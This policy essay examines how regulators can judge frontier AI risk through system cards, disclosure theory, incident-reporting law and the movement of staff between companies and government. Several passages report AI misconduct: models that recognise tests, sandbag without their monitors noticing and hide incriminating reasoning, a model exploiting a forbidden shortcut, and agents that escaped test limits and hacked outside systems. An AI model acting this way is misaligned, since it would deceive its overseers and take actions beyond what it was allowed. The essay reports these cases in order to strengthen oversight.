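Suppose a developer reports that a model solves 12 percent of a set of dangerous tasks in one attempt. A criminal who fails can simply try again. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the share of tasks solved within ten attempts would be

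$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} = 1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$$

That would turn a reassuring figure into an alarming one. But the same 12 percent can arise in other ways:

| What lies behind the 12 percent | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| The model has a 12 percent chance on every task | 72% |
| It has a 24 percent chance on half the tasks and none on the rest | 47% |
| It always solves 12 percent of the tasks and never solves the others | 12% |

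Unequal difficulty always lowers the result, because extra attempts are wasted on tasks that the model either solves at once or cannot solve at all. Repeated attempts at a single task are also not independent, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge each time and tends to repeat its mistakes. But a user who learns from each failure and changes the prompt could do better than 72 percent.

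To choose between these figures, a reader needs the results for each task and each attempt, and needs to know whether the user could recognise a success. A hacker sees immediately whether a break-in worked, but someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out which one is right, so ten attempts are more useful to the hacker. An inexperienced official may simply take 12 percent to mean that the model usually fails.

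OpenAI's figures for prompt injection allow a rough calculation. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts would imply about 0.6 percent per attempt and about 45 percent within 100 attempts. Because scenarios differ in difficulty, 45 percent is an upper limit for an attacker who keeps trying without adapting.

Even a score of zero does not prove that a model will always behave well. After some OpenAI agents hacked another company during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation with very hard hacking problems and a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. How much a zero shows also depends on the number of runs. If a model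 behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### When a model recognises the test

More attempts and better scoring help little if a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for this in the reasoning that Astra writes before it answers. The company calls reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored *metagaming*, and uses *oversight gaming* for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Both measures miss cases in which the model detects a test but does not mention it in its written reasoning. OpenAI revised its system card six days after the release to make this limit more prominent.

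A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to its behavior. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it can deliberately underperform in a test without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI discovered this second ability largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so the finding doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do so. Even so, it makes a low test score weaker evidence that a model is weak. The trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing that it was under evaluation.

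One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra and counted about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol. Such tasks should be hard for a model to distinguish from real ones. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain some of the drop. To find out how much, a regulator would need records of the model's actions in each task as well as its written reasoning.

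Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related doubt about alignment tests. When a model's score improves, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on that kind of test. Neither a regulator nor the developer can resolve this doubt by reading the system card more closely, whereas the developer could hand over the missing attacks and transcripts.

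### Reading a document by an interested party

Even when a developer knows the answer, it has reasons to present it favourably. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision-maker can still get the truth from such a source. Their model assumes that the source can withhold facts or state them vaguely but cannot lie.

Suppose risk has five levels and a developer wants its model to appear as safe as possible. Its report is a range of levels, $S$, which must contain the true level, $r$. A *sceptical* reader assumes the worst level the report allows, $\max S$. Because $S$ contains $r$, $\max S$ can never be lower than $r$, so the developer does best with a report whose maximum is exactly $r$. If the true level is 3, reporting "4 or below" would make the reader assume 4, so the developer reports "3 or below" and the reader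 learns the true level. If the developer reports nothing, the reader assumes level 5.

A naive reader who takes the middle of the range does much worse. If the true level is 4, the developer can truthfully report "between 1 and 4", and the reader will estimate 2.5.

Scepticism works only if the reader knows what the source knows and what it wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informants can make up for a reader's ignorance if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever the reader is about to decide wrongly, one of them has both the evidence to prevent it and a reason to present it. Without such opposition, competition is not generally enough for an uninformed or naive reader.

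According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version of a risk report issued in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A sceptical reader of the public version would have assumed a figure just under 2, but a casual reader had no particular reason to think it was so close.

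But even the sceptic would have missed how uncertain Anthropic was. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public sentence presented this uncertain estimate as a flat statement. That breaks the model's rule that the range must include the truth as far as the source knows it, though it isn't a lie in the ordinary sense.

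Regulators also need to know that a test exists before they can treat its omission as a bad sign. Even then, the omission may have an innocent explanation. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when disclosure harms a firm, for instance by helping its rivals, the firm withholds middling news as well as bad news, so the reader can no longer assume the worst. A regulator that must defend its decisions in court also can't treat every gap as proof of danger.

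A regulator cannot fully rely on rival developers to scrutinise each other's safety claims. OpenAI and Anthropic each gain if the other's model looks less safe, but both lose if the public decides that frontier models in general are too dangerous to release. They also do not have each other's internal records.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, out of a possible 100 points. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall in the average came from adding new indicators and companies to the index. A company can also score high without having safe models, because the index measures only disclosure.

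Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, whether its results apply elsewhere, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. They propose audits by independent experts with access to confidential material, rather than full publication, because many of the missing details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Cotra doubts that the claims are ready for auditing, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. If Cotra is right, the model's assumption that a reader can catch a false statement does not hold for the most serious risks.

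### The redacted evidence about Anthropic

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), an outside organization with private access, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An official with a background in survey research could have raised similar objections without access to a model.

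Ordinary readers could not check other parts of the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The terms of such reviews affect how much a reader can infer from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company has this right, readers see only the reviews it allows to be published, and they might never learn that a vetoed review existed.

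Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study made under different terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so sceptical readers at least know roughly where the gaps are, which unmarked omissions would have hidden.

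On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this disagreement nearly four months after that mid-July date.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Three days later he asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham answered by reading from a letter in which the UK AI Security Institute told him there was evidence that this was speeding up development, but that "how far this goes is highly uncertain". Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's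 AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not give the committee the full report, which White accepted "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

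In a letter of the same day, Byrne (2026) replied that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is the stronger one. Anthropic's case against publication is serious because an account of how it speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and so increase the risk that METR was assessing. But that case is much weaker against sharing a single confidential copy, unless the company expects a leak, which White does not suggest.

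It is less clear how much the committee would learn. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain what to conclude from it overall. Members of Parliament would need expert help to interpret it any better.

### The case for developers' own documents

Despite these gaps, system cards contain evidence that no outside body could produce alone. Only OpenAI could replay tens of thousands of its employees' tasks with an unreleased model. It could also see the model's reasoning and compare training versions.

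Developers also publish unfavourable results. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, but that rating also advertises a powerful product, which weakens it as evidence of candour. A developer has little to gain commercially from announcing that a new model is harder to monitor than the last one, or that it can underperform in tests without being detected. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning suggests taking such admissions at face value, since a company trying to look safe would have no reason to make them up. There is more reason to doubt the company's favourable results.

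System cards often include outsiders' findings, which can reveal a weakness in the developer's own test. The Astra card includes findings from Gray Swan, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figure of 99.79 percent on prompt injection would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5 percent measures something different, but it allows for persistent attackers and suggests that the problem remains.

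### How late governments hear of incidents

A system card is a forecast of how a model will behave, and incidents after testing show where the forecast was wrong. Governments have depended on developers to tell them about these incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as the magazine *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A developer can release a new model in less time than that, as Anthropic did when it released the successor to Mythos 5.1 after only ten weeks.

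In July, OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

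Three days later the minister updated Parliament on the summer's incidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described agents that took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A public body that runs its own agents can therefore learn about such failures directly, but it will see only a small fraction of them, because companies and their customers run far more agents than any government laboratory.

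### What the law requires developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings disclosure a little closer to the conditions in Milgrom and Roberts's model, where no one lies.

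The law's definition of an incident is narrow, however. It mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a government portal without hurting anyone would probably fall outside it. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law gives no agency a routine right to demand the underlying test data. The attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, would have to seek the data through an investigation or a lawsuit.

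The EU goes further. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that carries systemic risk by the time they release the model. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to check a score, but they can reveal a bad question, a refusal counted as a failure, or a model discussing the test. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

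Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and request access through an interface or to the source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could demand the transcripts and attacks missing from a published card if its staff know which ones to ask for.

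Britain has no comparable law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists what British regulation lacks, including statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reporting.

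## Experts who move between AI companies and government

Experts who move between AI companies and government take with them unwritten knowledge that a regulator cannot get by demanding documents. How much of that knowledge a government keeps, and what it gives up in return, depends on whether the experts are joining or leaving government and who employs them next.

### Four kinds of movement

| Movement | Knowledge that moves | Who has it after the person leaves | Incentive |
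|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a company to government | Current methods and know-how | The company, which also learns how government works; government keeps what colleagues picked up | To please the employer they will return to |
| Permanent hiring from a company | The same, though it goes out of date | Government, in the form of written tests and trained colleagues | To protect any shares in the old employer, or the chance of going back |
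| Departure to a company | Knowledge of government's tests, plans and staff | The company; government keeps its records | To impress possible employers, or to avoid annoying them |
| Officials stationed inside a company | How the company works from day to day | Government, if the official passed it on | To stay on good terms with the hosts |

Secondment is the quickest way to bring a government up to date, because someone on secondment from an AI company may have been working on the latest models a week earlier. It may also leave the government with the least lasting expertise, because learning the job takes up more of a short stay. If learning takes six months, someone on a one-year secondment spends half the posting on it, while someone who stays three years spends a sixth.

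How much a government body keeps after a secondment ends depends on the work the secondee did. If the secondee wrote a test with two civil servants, the body keeps the test and two people who can change it. It keeps very little if the secondee mostly answered colleagues' questions, and its staff may even have put less effort into finding things out themselves, because asking was easier.

### When officials expect to leave

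The usual fear about officials leaving government is that, while in office, they go easy on firms that might hire them. The best evidence for this comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent application decisions to the examiners who made them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points.

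Several findings suggest that examiners were lenient because they hoped to be hired, rather than because they admired the firms they later joined. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. It extended to other firms near the eventual employer, which the examiner might also have hoped to join. Examiners who later left the patent office were also more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed were not. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. The decisions also seem to have been worse, since patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality.

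In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. They counted a case as tougher if it brought higher damages, led to criminal proceedings or named the chief executive. The 103 lawyers who left for private law firms had won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues.

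A clearer pattern appeared among SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency. When the firm was at the 75th percentile for this specialisation rather than the median, the lawyer's SEC cases had 28 percent higher damages, were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and were 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Such firms presumably want expertise, and a lawyer can show it by being a difficult opponent while at the SEC.

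However, certain outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used CVs to trace the careers of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More officials left for banks when enforcement was strict, and more people joined the regulators too. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at such times. Lucca and colleagues think that officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge, which would give them a reason to favour complex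 rules over leniency. They concede that the test is naive. It cannot connect an official's decisions to the bank that hired them, and strict enforcement may simply make banks want more experts.

Officials who leave for a company can also make it safer. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. On the day of the announcement, the firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to the industry. In the next quarter, share-price volatility specific to the firm fell by about 7.5 percent of its average level. Neither happened when the recruit came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire, though they could observe only public enforcement. The recruit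 may not have caused the fall in risk, because a firm under pressure from its regulator might plan both to take fewer risks and to hire a former official.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because the officials had different things to offer future employers. A patent examiner can win favor with a law firm by granting the approval it wants, since the firm sees the examiner's name on the decision. An SEC lawyer can impress a law firm by winning high damages against its client, which show the lawyer's skill and hurt the client more than the firm.

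Developers value people who can find a model's weaknesses, so an AI evaluator who hopes to join one has a reason to search hard. But the company whose model is being tested is also a likely employer, as patent law firms are for patent examiners, and there are far fewer frontier developers than patent law firms. An ambitious evaluator might therefore search thoroughly but play down how serious the findings are or not press for publication, which a count of reported flaws would not reveal.

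Such moves are much more common at some agencies than at others. Of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest listed American companies, 495 had worked in government, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Of those 495, 65 came from the Federal Reserve and 13 from the SEC, but few or none came from the aviation and environmental regulators. Only 128 had moved within the same sector. AI evaluators would probably stay in their field much more often, since their skills are worth most to the companies whose models they test.

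### Sharing the industry's outlook

Another worry is that recruits from industry bring their old employer's way of thinking with them. The SEC study offers some reassurance. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. Managers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were more cautious in 2009, when they were expanding bank supervision by 18.2 percent. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) calls many recruits' industry experience valuable but warns that a supervisor's perspective can take time to develop.

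Regulatory capture usually means officials serve an industry because they gain from it, through bribes, funding for their agency or the prospect of a better-paid job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes another form, *cultural capture*, in which officials absorb the industry's assumptions and sincerely believe that what suits the industry is good for the public. Kwak argues that officials are more easily persuaded by people they know socially, people of higher status and people they see as members of their own group.

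Kwak illustrates this with an incident from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. When an executive mistook an official from an existing bank regulator for one of the bureau's staff, the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Rules against bribery have no effect on an official who thinks like this, and neither does a ban on joining the industry if the official never meant to leave government. But cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak admits that there are always several possible explanations for a person's belief, and before the financial crisis there were respectable arguments for deregulating banks. The supporting evidence comes largely from experiments. In one, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. This shows that status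 can sway people for no good reason, but a bargaining game among strangers is very different from a regulator's decision.

Kwak argues that status has the most influence where people find it hard to learn for themselves, which matters particularly for AI. An official who cannot run a test has to decide whom to believe, and the best-paid researchers at the most famous company will seem a sensible choice. A public body that does its own testing has less need to defer, which may protect its independence as well as its understanding.

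Officials' reasons for taking the job also matter. Kwak contrasts bank regulators, few of whom joined to protect consumers, with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. People who join an AI safety institute because they fear the technology may resemble the environmental officials. However, some developers' staff have the same fears, and officials may be slower to notice that they share an outlook with them when that outlook is a fear of the technology.

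### Officials stationed inside companies

Bank supervisors who work closely with one company for years learn how it makes decisions and can hear of a problem before it reaches a formal report. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. A draft American bill would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies.

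David Beim, a finance professor, told the US Senate that the president of the New York Fed invited him to study systemic risk in the spring of 2009, after the financial crisis (Beim 2014). The confidential report criticized the New York Fed's own examiners. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the report found that examiners based inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and that many believed avoiding confrontation helped them get information. It also noted "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change.

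Officials can behave this way without taking a bribe or hoping for a job. An examiner who depends on a banker's goodwill for information has a professional reason to avoid a quarrel, and each concession may look sensible by itself. But the study doesn't show that examiners working from their own offices would have been tougher, since officials everywhere missed the risks before 2008. The problem seems to have been hard to fix. The U.S. Senate's record of a 2014 hearing, *Senate Hearing 113-570*, includes a complaint that the New York Fed was back to "business as usual" and refers to accounts by former employees of the teams examining JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs.

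A common safeguard is to rotate examiners between companies, for instance every five years, to limit how attached they become. But some of what they know about a company goes unused after they move. An examiner who needs a year to understand a bank spends a fifth of a five-year rotation learning, and half of a two-year one. Supervisors can reduce the loss by staggering the moves so that a newcomer always has experienced colleagues.

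Rotating examiners among AI developers would differ somewhat from rotating them among banks. There are so few frontier developers that an examiner could get to know several in one career and compare them. But companies would worry about examiners carrying secrets to a competitor. Rotation would also lose less lasting knowledge than it does in banking, because knowledge of a particular company's models goes out of date quickly. Knowledge of how the company makes decisions probably lasts longer.

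A regulator can also keep its staff in its own offices and send them to developers for particular inspections. They would hear less gossip but would spend their working days among other officials. If the British institute or an American one ever places people inside developers, the experience of bank supervisors suggests that their access should not depend on the developer's goodwill. Examiners with a legal right to information can still get it when the developer dislikes them.

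### Who has moved in AI

The UK AI Security Institute hired some of its senior staff from AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

These careers show that senior people make both kinds of move, but not what share of the technical staff came from developers, how long such people stay or how much pay they gave up. Those figures matter more for an institute's skill, because it can replace one well-known scientist more easily than a team that knows how its tests work.

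By October 2026 Irving was co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the programme for a parliamentary hearing on 13 October. The programme listed him alongside independent researchers, two of whom, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, had also worked at OpenAI. When an expert leaves for an independent group, a government loses an employee but can still call on them as a witness or adviser. The expert also has less reason to please a developer, unless the new group needs that developer's money or access to its models.

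The same programme shows how small this field is in Britain. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who had been chief of staff to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, followed an hour later. Kwak would expect old colleagues to find each other's arguments more persuasive than a stranger's. The fact that both men worked for Sunak is a good reason for the institute to record why it reaches its decisions, though it is not evidence that the connection has affected any test.

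Secondments are harder to identify, because companies and governments can work together without lending each other staff. In February 2025 the British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) summarises it as covering, among other things, joint research with the institute on AI capabilities and security risks, but does not mention secondments. In joint research the institute's staff can learn from the company's while each side keeps its own employees. They get less practice than they would from a year-long secondment, but nobody has to judge a company they are about to rejoin.

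### Sunak, Clifford and the rules on conflicts of interest

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former British ministers on the jobs they could take. In 2025 it advised on Rishi Sunak's part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. As prime minister, Sunak had launched the AI Safety Institute and convened the Bletchley summit. ACOBA did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward, since his only meeting with Anthropic was a round table in May 2023 and he had made no known decision specific to the company. It was more concerned about his inside knowledge and his access to government.

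For two years from his last day in office, Sunak was not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on government bids and contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister. A separate ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak told ACOBA that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

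These conditions suited the risks fairly well but did not last long. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year restrictions had expired by the autumn of 2026, when the institute's access to new models came into question. ACOBA reasoned correctly that his information would lose its value because AI and politics were changing fast, but a former prime minister's contacts last longer.

Matt Clifford's case was more difficult because he planned to hold a public post and a company job at the same time. Clifford wrote the British government's AI action plan and had been the prime minister's adviser on AI. Since 2022 he had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. In a January 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford*, a minister said that the adviser post was unpaid and that Clifford had declared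 his outside interests and agreed measures to deal with conflicts.

In September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, as The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported. The job was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role at Anthropic*, but he planned to keep chairing ARIA. Anthropic said he would take no part in ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with the business department. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

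Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in her House of Commons letter of 4 September to the AI minister. She asked what assessment had preceded the decision and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for the chair to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. That question matters because a chair who stepped aside from decisions about Anthropic would still know what the agency planned to fund, much of which involves AI.

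Clifford resigned on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026).

Liam Byrne wrote to the business secretary the same day. In his letter, the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when the minister had learned of the job and what criteria the department had used to decide that it could manage the conflict. He also asked whether the government would publish its assessments and review the rules on moves between senior public posts and major technology companies.

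ARIA funds research and does not regulate AI models, so the affair provides little evidence about whether officials can judge a model's risks, and more about how governments judge conflicts of interest. A department had examined and approved the arrangement, but it lasted less than a week after Parliament learned of it.

### What it would cost to stop people moving

Banning all such moves would make it harder for governments to recruit. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who have the strongest evidence of favouritism, warn that this evidence does not by itself justify restrictions. Talented people may refuse a public job if it bars them from the private work they do best, and the hope of a better job may make officials work harder while they are in government. After two years, patent examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000, while patent attorneys in private practice can start on as much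 as $160,000.

Bank regulators were already finding it harder to keep staff. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Lucca and colleagues found that the better educated left sooner. American law already makes some supervisors wait a year before taking pay from a bank they supervised. Lucca and colleagues, quoted in Cochrane (2014), caution against tightening such rules without changing officials' other incentives, the most obvious of which is pay.

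The case for letting experts move between companies and government is stronger in AI than in banking, because few people have learned how frontier models work without working for a company that makes them. If Britain had refused to hire from developers, its institute would have had neither Irving nor Leung. Some skilled testers work outside the companies, at METR for example, but METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Universities could train more people, but that would take years, and their students would have less experience with the largest models.

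A government can accept all this and still set conditions on these moves. It can hire a developer's former employees on condition that they sell their shares, and keep them off decisions about their old company for a year or two. It can let its evaluators leave for industry but require them to declare job talks as soon as the talks begin, so that someone else can take over the test. These rules would put off some recruits, but far fewer than a ban would. The need for expertise is a much weaker argument for letting one person hold a government job and an industry job at once, since ARIA could have asked Clifford for advice on AI without keeping him as its chair.

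## What reliance on consultants has done to government skills

Governments that lack expertise can also hire consultants for individual projects. They have done so for decades, so consultancy is a useful test of whether relying on outside knowledge erodes skill. The British Cabinet Office defines consultants as outsiders who fill a gap in knowledge, deliver a defined piece of work and take no part in a department's everyday business, according to *Lessons learned* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

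### The dependence loop

The economist Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that consultants make governments less capable. Organisations learn by doing difficult work, so when a ministry pays a consultancy to plan a new service, its officials lose the chance to learn from planning it. Mazzucato and Collington call this "Unlearning by not doing" in one of the book's headings. According to Michigan Public's (2023) summary of the argument, the consultants often share too little of what they learned, so the ministry stays dependent on them.

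The argument applies even to competent, honest consultants. Good consultants might do more harm to a ministry's skills than bad ones, since the ministry would have less reason to take the work back. Mazzucato and Collington do not want governments to stop using consultants. In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, they say that consultants should advise "from the sidelines" and not take charge.

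| What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A public body gives consultants work that its own staff could have done | Staff spend less time on that kind of work |
| Staff lose practice, and consultants keep most of what they learn | Staff end up less skilled than colleagues who did similar work themselves |
| The body cannot manage the next similar task | It hires consultants again for the same task, and its spending persists or grows |
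| Unskilled officials choose and supervise consultants badly | Results get worse or cost more |

Most of these predictions would also hold for a body that had been weak from the start. A ministry without engineers will hire engineering consultants year after year and supervise them badly, even if the first contract did not reduce its skills. The loop differs from ordinary weakness because it involves a loss of practice, which is hard to observe. To show this loss, researchers would have to test officials before and after a contract and compare them with officials who did the work themselves. The best statistical studies, which concern English hospitals, instead measure spending, costs and numbers of managers.

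### Consultants and costs in English hospitals

*The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) found that trusts running acute hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) were less efficient if they spent more on consultants, even after allowing for size, location, type of hospital and the previous year's efficiency. The study covered nearly every such trust from 2009/10 to 2012/13, with data on 120 to 128 trusts a year and 495 observations in all. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants. The finding contrasts with a 2010 claim by the consultancies' trade association that clients get back £6 on average for every £1 they spend.

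The effect is suspiciously large. An extra £100,000 of consultancy was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on an index of unit costs, where 100 is the national average. For a trust that spends about £300 million a year, that is about £300,000. The paper's text gives the increase in total costs as only about £880, which seems too low by a factor of a thousand. The underlying estimate is £11.70 per bed for every £1,000 of consultancy, so an extra £100,000 would be associated with about £880,000 in added costs at an average trust with 751 beds.

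Bad advice can cost several times the consultants' fee, for instance if it leads a hospital to sign an expensive building contract. But it is at least as likely that trusts with high costs had other problems and hired consultants to deal with them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested for this and found that spending on consultants in one year was also associated with lower efficiency in the next, and that low efficiency did not significantly predict spending on consultants.

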